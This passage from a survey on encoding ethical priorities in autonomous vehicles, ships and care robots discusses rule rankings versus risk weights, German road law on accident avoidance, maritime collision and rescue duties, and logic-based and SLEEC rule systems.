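Penlington and colleagues tested the new method on 150 recorded traffic scenes from the self-driving company Waymo. They ranked five rules: avoid collisions, stay on the correct side of the road, keep to the speed limit, arrive on time, and stay in lane. The new method tied with the one-rule-at-a-time method in 117 scenes and had lower average violations of all five rules. Most of the one-rule-at-a-time method's violations came from a few scenes, including two in which the car left the road and stopped.

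The team also built 15 versions of a scene in which another vehicle cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. Punctuality ranked above lane keeping, so the car should have moved into the free lane. With the older method it never did. With the new one it changed lanes in 14 versions, and the result was better under the ranking than the older method's in 13 of the 15. In one of the other two the car briefly exceeded the speed limit, and in the other the vehicle that cut in pushed it onto the shoulder. Largely because of those two runs, the car violated the top three rules more on average with the new method than with the older one.

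The weights in these driving tests never came close to a strict ranking. At step k, Penlington and colleagues set each rule's weight to that of the rule above it divided by (k + 1)^(1/8), and they stopped after 480 steps. The five final weights were roughly 1, 0.46, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.05, so avoiding a collision counted only about twice as much as staying on the correct side of the road, and 22 times as much as staying in lane. The planner's final sum therefore still allowed trade-offs between all five rules, and a reviewer would need to know the weight schedule and the number of steps as well as the ranking.

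### Weighing the risk to each person

A rulebook ranks kinds of violation, so it helps little when every path would break the same rule but affect a different person. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) instead generates many paths and estimates the risk that each poses to each road user. The car follows the best-scoring acceptable path for one short step, and then the planner runs again.

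Risk is the probability p of a collision multiplied by the harm H it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm comes from a formula fitted to US crash data, which uses mass, speed, and the angle and place of impact. In a collision, the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg cyclist at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a change of about 9.5 metres per second for the cyclist and 0.5 for the car. The planner ignores property damage. It also ignores age and gender, as German law on unavoidable accidents requires.

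The planner combines five principles:

- Minimise the overall risk. J_B is the average of everyone's risk.
- Treat people equally. J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- Protect whoever could be worst off. J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- Take responsibility into account. J_R adds up each person's risk multiplied by rᵢ, a number from 0 to just under 1 that measures how far that person created the danger.
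- Keep below a maximum acceptable risk. The planner takes a path above this limit only if every path exceeds it.

The first four go into a cost formula:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R.

(The printed formula repeats J_B in the last term, but the text describes J_R.) If at least one path is acceptable, the planner adds penalties for delay and discomfort. Otherwise it considers only risk.

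Equal treatment can have a strange effect. Suppose the car is passing between a pedestrian and a motorcyclist, and the greatest possible harm is the same on every path. With w_B = w_E = 1 and risks in parts per 10,000, three paths might compare as follows:

| Path | Pedestrian | Motorcyclist | Passenger | J_B | J_E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
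| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The planner chooses path 2, which raises the total risk by a third but spreads it evenly. Many people would accept that choice. But the planner also ranks path 3 above path 1, although path 3 is no safer for the pedestrian and is more dangerous for the other two. Philosophers call this levelling down, a familiar objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Someone who noticed the problem could avoid it here by giving equality a smaller weight.

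The responsibility term has a more serious fault. Geisslinger and colleagues want the car to give somewhat less weight to the risk to, say, a pedestrian who runs into the road to make the car stop. They state that the formula never gives the car a reason to increase that person's risk for no benefit. But J_B is an average and J_R, as printed, is a sum. With five road users, the pedestrian's risk R adds R/5 to J_B, while J_R subtracts rR. If r is above 0.2, the two terms together fall as R rises, so the formula partly rewards endangering the pedestrian. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would correct this.

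The published tests could not have revealed the fault, because they left responsibility out. The team ran 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded and some built to be dangerous, in which the other road users did not react to the car. They compared their ethical planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one, and the car's occupants to slightly more. The harm from the simulated accidents mostly confirmed this, but the total harm to all road users outside the car was similar under both planners. The team attributed this mismatch between risk and harm to inaccuracies in its risk estimates and to the small number of accidents.

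Geisslinger and colleagues got these results with equal weights, which they chose only as an example. They want society to agree on the weights and on the maximum acceptable risk, and they planned to study what users prefer. The simulations show that such a planner can shift risk from one group to another, but they don't determine how much risk it should shift.

Later work has questioned whose risk a planner should count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) objects that planners usually define risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle itself. It proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users, and it discusses an earlier design that distributes risk according to four ethical principles, as Geisslinger's cost formula does. Research on ranking rules has also moved toward weighing risk. A classical rulebook compares known outcomes,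 and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extends the method to uncertain ones.

### Small gains at the top and losses that weights can buy

Under a strict ranking, a tiny improvement on a high rule justifies any loss on a lower one. In Xiao and colleagues' third situation, for example, a hand-drawn path stayed above the minimum speed throughout but came slightly too close to a moving vehicle, a violation scored at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner rejected it for a path that avoided this violation but broke the minimum speed rule with a score of 0.742. A driver behind might have thought the first path far more sensible, and a car that suddenly slows in traffic also creates a danger.

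Weights avoid this, but they allow any harm to be traded for a large enough benefit. Suppose designers treat one extra chance in a million of seriously injuring a pedestrian as equal to a second's delay. The car will then accept ten extra chances in a million to save eleven seconds. The designers may have chosen that weight only to make the car drive smoothly in ordinary traffic.

Designers can soften a strict ranking by setting a threshold beyond which a rule no longer favours one path over another. If a rule requires one metre of clearance from obstacles, two metres is no better than one, so lower-ranked rules can decide between paths that meet the requirement. The ranking is still strict below the threshold, so a path with 0.99 metres of clearance ranks below any path with one metre that is no worse on higher-ranked rules, even if it does better on lower-ranked ones.

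They can also ignore small differences, as Penlington and colleagues did by applying a tolerance of 0.001 when comparing results. A tolerance works for two paths, but with three it can produce a cycle in which each path beats another. Suppose lower scores are better, and paths X, Y and Z score 0, 0.0008 and 0.0016 on collisions and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on lane keeping. Y beats X because their collision scores count as equal and Y keeps to its lane better. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because their collision scores differ by more than the tolerance. The planner's choice could then depend on the order in which it compares the paths.

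In practice, the two methods overlap. Geisslinger's maximum acceptable risk works like a rule ranked above all the weights, since no saving of time can justify exceeding it while an acceptable path remains. A rulebook with merged rules uses weights within each rank. Combining the methods seems the most defensible design, because people can forbid the trade-offs they find intolerable and assign weights to the rest. It requires them to decide which trade-offs to forbid and to check the weights against specific cases.

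### How well rankings match people's judgements

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) tested a rulebook against human preferences. The team collected 19 rules and sorted them into seven groups, because ranking the rules individually would allow more than 10³⁵ orders. The test used a public dataset in which people had compared pairs of paths in 92 traffic scenarios. The data did not suit the rules on progress and comfort, so the team used the other five groups, in this order: immediate safety, staying on the correct part of the road, keeping a safe margin, driving predictably, and precautions against future danger.

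The rulebook matched people's preferences about 81% of the time. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the same kind of data, reached about 82%. A typical individual in the dataset agreed with the group's overall preference about 84% of the time, so the rulebook did nearly as well as a person would, without having learned from the data.

Chang and colleagues also looked for the best order in each scenario, keeping immediate safety at the top, and agreement rose to about 86%. This figure overstates how well the rulebook matches people's preferences, because the team chose each order using the same preferences that they then tested it on. The four remaining groups have 24 possible orders, and even the best one for each scenario left about one preference in seven unexplained. Some of that is disagreement between people, but some may come from trade-offs that no order of these groups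 can express.

In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the default ranking favoured swerving to give them more room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. The ranking seems to have lacked a way to account for this. A clearance rule that doesn't consider who closed the gap will misjudge such cases, which supports including responsibility, as both nuTonomy's rulebook and Geisslinger's formula do.

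The rulebook's agreement with people also depended on how the team measured a violation. For the rule about staying on the correct side of the road, they first required the whole car to be on that side. When they required only its centre to be there, 69 of the rulebook's preferences reversed and its agreement with people fell to about 79%, although the ranking had not changed.

There is less evidence about people's views on weighing risks than on ranking rules. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a virtual driving study in support of minimising overall risk, but they had not yet asked anyone to judge their planner's choices or its weights. Even high agreement would show only that a planner matches common opinion about ordinary traffic, because few of the comparisons involve the rare emergencies in which the ranking or the weights matter most.

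### Learned systems without a ranking

Many newer driving systems learn from recordings of human drivers or from trial and error in simulation. Their developers do not have to write down priorities, and the usual tests do not require them to. Chang and colleagues found that the main benchmarks either measure objectives separately or combine collisions, progress, comfort and other measures into a single weighted score. A developer who trains a system to do well on such a score has accepted its weights, perhaps without discussing them.

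Some datasets use priorities only to explain what a car did. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes a collection of difficult driving scenes with written reasoning about the car's actions. An AI model drafts the reasoning using a four-level priority hierarchy, and people check it. The annotator already has the path that the car took and must choose a driving decision that matches it. A system trained on this material could therefore learn to give a convincing reason for any path, including one that a strict ranking would have rejected.

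A car's behaviour on the road also does not show whether its software ranks rules or weighs risks. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved towards the opposite lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the first as putting collision avoidance above lane keeping, and the second as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A ranking in the software could have produced these manoeuvres, but so could weights or habits learned from human drivers.

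Engineers can still use a rulebook to test a learned system from outside. Chang and colleagues tested two driving programs, one written by hand and the other trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. They searched simulated traffic for situations in which the programs broke the rules. In common situations without pedestrians or cyclists, the learned program broke at least one rule in 97% of runs and the handwritten one in 77%. These figures are a poor guide to everyday driving because the search was looking for failures. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, which the team reconstructed from Californian collision reports, the learned program's violations were less serious on average than the handwritten program's.

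Such a test can reveal that a car ranks comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. If the car uses a rulebook, an engineer can reorder the rules and rerun the test. A purely learned system has no explicit rules to reorder, so the developers have to change the training data or the reward and hope that the new behaviour also holds in situations they have not tested.

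## What the law settles in advance on the road and at sea

Legislators have already fixed some of the priorities for engineers who choose a ranking or a set of weights for a car. German road law contains a short ranking with human life at the top. The collision regulations at sea instead assign each vessel a role, either giving way or holding its course, and allow a navigator to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

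### A short ranking in German law

The German ranking began with the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the transport minister appointed in 2016. A former constitutional judge led it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, car makers and a Catholic bishop. The Ethics Commission (2017) published 20 rules, and the German federal government later drew on them for a law on driverless cars. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), took effect in July 2021 almost unchanged.

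Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that works as follows:

- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it considers how important each one is, and protecting human life has the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one person's life or another's, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics. The official reasons for the bill mention age, sex, and physical or mental constitution.

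| Conflict | Road Traffic Act and its 2022 decree | Ethics Commission |
|---|---|---|
| A person's life or property | Life first | Life first |
| An injury or property damage | Depends on the importance of each interest | Accept the property damage |
| An animal or property | Depends on the importance of each interest | Highly developed animals before simple property damage |
| A child or a pensioner | No weighting by age | No distinction by age |
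| One person or several | No rule | No sacrificing one to save others; no agreement if all are already in danger |
| An occupant or someone outside the car | People outside must not rank below occupants | People who did not help create the risk must not be sacrificed |

The decree's rule against favouring a car's occupants followed a statement by a Mercedes representative that the company's cars would put their occupants first. A manufacturer can comply by treating everyone equally or by favouring people outside the car.

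The Ethics Commission recognised that putting people before property could sometimes injure more people than the original accident. A car that hits a road tanker to spare a pedestrian may cause an oil spill, and damage to a power line could black out a city. The Commission kept the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most accidents. It also wanted cars to take further consequences into account where they can assess them. A system like Ethan does less than this when it labels a route only with the damage to a power line.

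In January 2026 the government proposed changing section 1e, but only the part on vehicle approvals. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) lets manufacturers use a European approval instead of a German one. The ranking does not change, and cars with either approval must follow it. The Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) records that parliament passed the bill on 26 March with amendments to other parts.

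### Numbers of people and small risks

If a car must hit either one person or three, section 1e neither requires nor forbids it to spare the three. Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity rules out trading lives against each other. The Commission relied on a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. But the Commission also thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims might be justifiable.

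The Commission reconciled these views by looking at when people make the decision. At design time, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the programming lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in each person's interest, including those it will later harm. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may injure a few people but lowers everyone's risk when nobody yet knows who will be injured.

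The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is hard to meet. Suppose a town has 9,000 people who usually walk in groups and 1,000 who usually cycle alone. Over some period, cars kill nine walkers and one cyclist, so each person's risk is 1 in 1,000. If the cars were programmed to steer away from groups, they might instead kill three walkers and three cyclists. Total deaths would fall from ten to six, and each walker's risk would fall to 1 in 3,000, but each cyclist's risk would triple, so the vaccination argument doesn't justify this programming.

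The Commission also considered emergencies in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable, but the members could not agree and recommended further study. The legislature also left the question open, so a manufacturer has to settle it in the software or let the outcome depend on how the planner happens to work.

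The Act ranks kinds of harm, but a car's planner deals with chances of harm. If "highest priority" means a strict ranking, a car should wreck two parked cars to spare a pedestrian a one-in-a-million risk of death. A car that consistently followed this ranking could hardly drive, since every trip carries some risk to life. Someone therefore has to decide when a risk is small enough to ignore. Some planners do this by setting a maximum acceptable risk, but the Act gives no figure for it.

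The ban on personal characteristics can also conflict with an accurate estimate of harm. An older pedestrian is more likely than a younger one to die from the same impact. A planner that includes age in its injury estimate will give older people more protection, although nobody has assigned a value to their lives. The ban most plausibly covers this too, because the planner's choice between two people would depend on their ages. Leaving out age makes the planner's prediction of who will die less accurate.

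The German federal government defended the law's generality, arguing that rules for specific dilemmas would always have gaps, while an abstract rule could set a framework for programming. The Commission had gone further in its Rule 8, stating that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. It pointed out that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, and that a court can judge culpability only afterwards, when it knows the circumstances.

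### Stopping and asking a person

Section 1e covers everyday conflicts between making progress and obeying traffic law. A car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must enter a "minimal-risk state", usually by stopping somewhere safe. It then sends a human supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and data about the situation, and the supervisor decides whether to permit the manoeuvre.

The official reasons describe an obstacle blocking one lane of a two-lane road with a solid centre line. Human drivers take turns to go round it. Under nuTonomy's rulebook, a car could cross the line by itself, but the German car has to stop and get a supervisor's approval. This keeps a person responsible for the decision to cross, but traffic may build up while the car waits, and one supervisor may be responsible for several cars.

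If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and return to the minimal-risk state. In Arkin's design for armed robots, two people together could overrule the machine's refusal, but section 1e provides no such override. Leaving it out makes sense if stopping is nearly always safer, as it usually is on a quiet street. On a railway crossing, however, refusing could be fatal if the car wrongly classifies a safe way off the tracks as dangerous.

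The 2022 decree also requires a supervisor to find out why a car stopped before letting it leave the minimal-risk state. If the stopped car endangers traffic, someone must remove it from the road at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards. The government foresaw that a fallback could create a new conflict and put safety ahead of the investigation.

German law also avoids some conflicts by allowing driverless cars to operate only in approved areas. The official reasons for the law suggest excluding places with unguarded level crossings if the car cannot follow the rules there. The authority that approves the area disregards unforeseeable circumstances such as natural disasters. This is reasonable for an approval procedure, since nobody can inspect a road for unpredictable events, but the car must still respond appropriately when one occurs.

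Other road rules also specify the fallback in more detail than the priorities. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires a car to start a minimum-risk manoeuvre if its driver does not respond to a request to take over. Swiss rules require a similar manoeuvre and, like German law, give protecting human life the highest priority. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it does not rank one person's safety against another's. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

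### Who gives way at sea, and until when

The international collision regulations date from 1972 and took effect in 1977. Suppose an uncrewed survey ship is heading north at 10 knots. A freighter to its left is heading east at the same speed, and each is two nautical miles from where their courses cross. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 12 minutes.

When two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way. The freighter must therefore give way, and the survey ship is the "stand-on" vessel, the one with right of way. *Rule 17* gives the stand-on vessel different duties as the encounter develops. The US version for inland waters, *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*, has the same stages:

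1. The stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed.
2. It may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action.
3. It must act once the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. It then has to take "such action as will best aid to avoid collision".

The regulations attach no times or distances to these stages. For the survey ship, they might fall as follows:

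| Time to collision | Distance between the ships | Survey ship's position under Rule 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 2.8 nautical miles | Must keep its course and speed |
| 6 minutes | 1.4 nautical miles | May act if the freighter has clearly failed to |
| 4 minutes | 0.9 nautical miles | Must act if the freighter needs four minutes to get clear |
| 2 minutes | 0.5 nautical miles | Must act even if the freighter needs only two |

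Someone has to judge when the freighter's failure becomes apparent. If it turns 5 degrees to the right with seven minutes left, the ships will pass about 130 metres apart, which is hardly appropriate for two vessels of that size. A 30-degree turn would separate them by about 790 metres. For turns between these two, a navigator has to consider whether the freighter has finished turning, how well it handles and how much space the waters allow.

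When the survey ship must act also depends on the freighter. A heavily loaded freighter takes longer to get clear, so the survey ship's duty to act begins earlier, but the survey ship may lack information about the load. If the freighter is agile and the survey ship is slow, the duty may begin only when the survey ship can no longer avoid a collision by itself. A slow vessel should therefore act before the duty begins, once it is permitted to.

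Under Rule 17, if circumstances allow, the survey ship must also not turn left for a vessel on its left side, because both ships could turn toward the same point. With six minutes left, each ship is one nautical mile from the crossing point. If the survey ship turned west just as the freighter belatedly turned south to pass behind it, they would still collide, at the corner of a square opposite the original crossing point. If the survey ship turned east, the two would move apart.

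A third vessel can make the rules conflict. Suppose a ferry is also approaching on a collision course, from the survey ship's right. The survey ship must hold its course for the freighter but keep clear of the ferry, and it can't do both. Rule 2 covers such cases by requiring navigators to consider all dangers and special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, that may make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Under Rule 2, following the other rules also does not excuse neglecting a precaution that good seamanship or the circumstances require.

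Earlier regulations gave the stand-on vessel less freedom. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained that the new Rule 17 would let the vessel act "somewhat earlier than is now permitted". The drafters gave up some predictability to give navigators more time. Admiralty courts still start by expecting vessels to follow the rules, and they examine afterwards whether a departure was justified. An autonomous vessel's developers have to decide when a departure is justified before they know which ships it will meet.

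### Turning the collision rules into software

A navigation program first has to establish whether there is a risk of collision. It can do this by calculating how close two vessels will come if neither changes course or speed. If r is the other vessel's position relative to its own and v is the other's relative velocity, the closest approach comes after a time

t = −(r · v) / |v|²,

and the distance between the vessels is then |r + vt|. For the survey ship and the freighter, t is 12 minutes and the distance is zero. If the freighter had started 0.3 nautical miles further back, the two would pass about 390 metres apart. A program with a safety distance of 300 metres would see no risk, while one set to 900 metres would apply the crossing rules. Its developers have settled part of the law's meaning by choosing that distance.

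The program then classifies the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking, works out which vessel must give way, and rejects or penalises manoeuvres that break the rules. The stand-on role is the difficult part. If collision avoidance strictly outranked holding course, any reduction in risk would justify leaving the course, so the survey ship would turn away at the first sign of risk. This would defeat the purpose of the rule, because other ships rely on the stand-on vessel to be predictable.

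A developer could instead program the ship to hold its course until six minutes before a collision and then look for an escape. This rule is easy to test, but six minutes may be too late for a slow ship in open water and too early in a harbour, where vessels routinely pass close together. A better program would estimate how long each vessel needs to get clear and check whether the other vessel has begun a sufficient turn. Its developers must still decide how certain the program has to be that the freighter is not giving way.

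The collision rules did not work in the Naval Postgraduate School's simulations, but commercial developers have since tried collision-avoidance systems in heavy traffic. In early 2022 the Japanese container ship *Suzaku* sailed about 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay, one of the world's busiest waterways, to Ise Bay and back. Orca AI, which supplied its navigation system, reported that the ship made 107 collision-avoidance manoeuvres without human intervention.

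That is good evidence that software can handle routine encounters. But we can't tell from the total of 107 how often the ship had right of way and had to decide that another vessel was not going to give way. Those encounters test the judgement that Rules 2 and 17 require, so a trial should count them separately and record how early the ship acted and whether the other vessel turned at the same time.

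### People in distress and a ship with no crew

The law is clearer at sea when a mission conflicts with saving someone's life. Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires countries to make ship masters help anyone in danger of being lost at sea and go as fast as possible to rescue people in distress. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea also requires masters to respond if they are in a position to help, whoever reports the emergency. A master who does not go must record the reason in the ship's log.

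A delivery deadline or an unfinished survey does not excuse a ship's master from the duty to help people in danger at sea. The master need only do what one can reasonably expect, and need not put the ship, its crew or its passengers in serious danger. When nobody is on board, only the danger to the ship still counts. Read literally, Article 98 would therefore allow an uncrewed ship to stay away from a rescue that seriously endangered it, even if people drowned. That exception makes most sense for ships with people on board, and planners can choose to risk more than the law requires, for example by ordering a ship to follow a lifeboat until the ship runs out of fuel.

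An uncrewed vessel also has fewer ways to help, because it has nobody to launch a boat or pull a swimmer from the water. It may still be able to relay a distress call, send the position to a rescue centre, stay nearby with its lights on, or release a life raft if it carries one. A survey craft that travels at 3 knots takes ten hours to cover 30 nautical miles, so relaying the call may be all it can usefully do. It is unclear whether every small uncrewed submarine counts as a ship under these conventions.

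Mission orders can include the duty to assist people in distress, but planners have to change more than one branch. In the naval school's search-and-sample mission, a distress call fits none of the three possible reports well. Treating it as a constraint, for example, might send the vehicle to a routine rendezvous. Adding a distress report and a goal of assisting people would increase the branch table from 15 entries to 24. The planners would also have to relax the rule that keeps the vehicle 1,000 metres from surface vessels, so that it could approach the boat in distress.

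The duty falls on the ship's master, who would not be on board an uncrewed ship. In 2023 a working group at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master who has the means to intervene but need not be on board. The IMO's draft code for autonomous ships also requires a fallback state for a ship that can no longer operate within its planned limits. Under its 2025 timetable, the IMO was to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, and a mandatory code was to take effect in 2032.

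A master on shore can decide whether to break off a survey to answer a distress call if the link to the ship works. If the link has failed, a fallback that stops the ship or sends it to port could keep it from reaching people it has just detected in the water. The planners therefore have to decide before departure whether a nearby emergency overrides the fallback.

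## Working out the conflict during operation

If a ship has lost its link to shore and its planners never decided whether a rescue overrides its fallback, only the ship's own software can settle the question. Ethan makes part of this kind of decision in flight, by comparing plans under a ranking that people fixed before take-off. Other researchers want to leave more of the decision until the vehicle is under way. Their programs infer who would suffer harm and why, choose between exceptions to a rule, or replan when the current plan stops serving the people it affects. All these programs still depend on earlier human choices, which are easy to overlook because they are built into definitions, thresholds and lists of whose interests count.

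### Logic programs that trace causes

In 2022, Brutzman and colleagues compared their method with the logic programs of Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, three researchers in Paris. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), the three wanted to shift moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They objected that the programmers of an earlier system had simply labelled each killing as intentional or unintentional.

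Their program combines answer set programming and the event calculus. In answer set programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. The rules can include defaults. For example, the solver can conclude by default that a bird flies, then drop that conclusion if the programmer adds the fact that the bird is a penguin. The event calculus describes change over time using facts that can change, such as a train's position, and events that make them true or false. Each event can happen only if certain facts hold, and most facts stay true until an event ends them.

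Berreby and colleagues tested the program on the trolley problem. A runaway train starts on section 0 of the main track and moves one section per time step. Five people are on section 4, one person is on section 3 of a side track, and another stands on a bridge. The agent can switch the train to the side track or push the person on the bridge onto section 2. The program works out what follows from each action:

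- If the agent throws the switch, the train kills the person on the side track at time 4. The switch itself prevents the crash with the five.
- If the agent pushes the person off the bridge, the train hits that person at time 2 and stops. This crash prevents the crash with the five.

The program then applies the doctrine of double effect, the same principle that kept the smart home from evacuating. One of its rules forbids an action that causes one bad event which then prevents another. Pushing breaks this rule because the death on the track saves the five. Throwing the switch does not, because the five would survive even if the side track were empty. Another rule compares the numbers of people, so the program would reject throwing the switch if the five were on the side track and the one on the main track.

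The trolley program inferred from the chain of causes that pushing a person uses them as a means, so it could evaluate a new track layout without anyone adding a moral label. People still supplied the layout, the effects of each action, the doctrine and the rule that every person counts equally. The program has only one agent and its outcomes are certain, although Brutzman and colleagues say the method handles several agents and uncertain effects.

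Deciding what caused what can also be difficult. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle that Billy would otherwise have shattered, Suzy still caused the damage. The 2015 program handles such cases by following the events that actually happened. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and Bourgne, 2022) replaces this with a more careful definition from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result.

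### One case, several verdicts

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divided the program into four parts: what happens, what causes what, which outcomes are good and which actions are right. Someone can replace one part without changing the others. In their example, a doctor must choose between three experimental treatments for 100 patients.

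| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Under Gamma, 30 of the cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The team ran eight ethical principles on the case, once with helpfulness as the measure of a good outcome and once with the right to life. Five of the principles gave these results:

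| Principle | Permitted if helpfulness counts | Permitted if the right to life counts |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best total outcome | Gamma | Alpha |
| Benefits must outweigh costs | Beta, Gamma | All three |
| Avoid the worst single consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |
| Never kill | None | None |

The first row reverses because of how the program scores outcomes. Under helpfulness, a cure scores +1 and a death −1, so the totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. Under the right to life, a death still scores −1, but every outcome that does not violate the right scores +1, including leaving a patient ill. A hospital that chose this principle for its reassuring name would be scoring an untreated patient the same as a cured one. The totals become 80 − 20 = 60 for Alpha, 75 − 25 = 50 for Beta and 70 − 30 = 40 for Gamma.

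The program also reports its eight verdicts without choosing between them. A vehicle can carry out only one action, so someone has to pick the principle and the weights for different people and values before departure.

### Could a commander follow it?

Brutzman and colleagues object that the detail in Berreby's programs may make them hard for human commanders to understand, but they report no test of this with officers.

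The objection is weak if it concerns a single verdict. For the push, the printed output shows that the crash with the person from the bridge prevented the crash with the five, which an officer could understand after a short briefing. Predicting verdicts is much harder. Naval mission orders give the next step for each result, whereas an officer reading Berreby's rules would have to work through causes, preventions and exceptions for every situation the vehicle might meet. The naval case for accountability depends on officers being able to make such predictions.

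Detail can also hide mistakes. In the published output for the switch, the train is on both tracks at time 1, because it moves along the main track in the same step that the switch diverts it. The program then stops the train on the main track, although none of the printed rules causes this, so the full code presumably contains another rule. None of this changes the verdict. But the naval group missed a mismatch in its own much simpler test log, so short orders do not guarantee a careful review either. A fair comparison would give officers both versions of a mission and ask them to predict what the vehicle will do in ten unfamiliar situations.

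### Rules with "unless"

SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, stay closer to ordinary language. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and users write them together for a particular machine and its abilities. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a nursing home. When a resident asks a robot to open the curtains, it does so unless the resident is undressed. In that case it refuses and explains why, but if the resident is also highly distressed, it opens them.

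If the resident is both undressed and highly distressed, both exceptions apply and the robot opens the curtains. If the rule listed distress first and undress second, the curtains would stay closed. The order of the exceptions therefore ranks relief from distress above modesty. People set this ranking when they write the rule, and at run time the robot only has to establish which conditions hold.

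Rules by different authors can contradict each other. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a home-care robot with two rules about calling for help:

- If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- If the person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person refuses, in which case do not call for four minutes.

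Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, but the refusal forbids one until the fourth. A model checker can find this clash before anyone installs the robot. Some tools compare the rules in pairs. LEGOS-SLEEC examines all the rules together, and also looks for rules that fail to prevent a listed harm or that stop the robot from doing its job.

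Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The ban then always ends before the two-minute deadline for the smoke alarm, so the formal contradiction disappears. But if the alarm sounds just after the refusal, the robot must still wait almost a minute before reporting a fire. An exception for smoke would remove both the contradiction and the delay, and the robot would still respect the person's refusal of help after a fall.

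Consent causes similar conflicts in other systems. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a rule that protects a patient's autonomy and privacy blocks a message that another rule requires the system to send to a caregiver. The checking tools identify such conflicts, and people resolve them. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model that helps the experts understand and repair the rules, again before deployment.

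### Enforcing the rules on working robots

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a system that applies SLEEC rules while a robot works. They call it SLEEC@run.time. It wraps around the robot's own software in three parts:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into yes-or-no conditions, such as "the room is too warm".
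2. An enforcer runs the rules on those conditions and determines what the robot must do.
3. An executor turns that obligation into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

This enforcer both blocks and orders actions, whereas Arkin's governor for armed robots mainly blocks them. Staff can upload new rules while the robot is running, without changing its other software.

The team wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. One applies during training. If the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

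- If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
- If the robot has already encouraged them, ask on its screen how they want to continue.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

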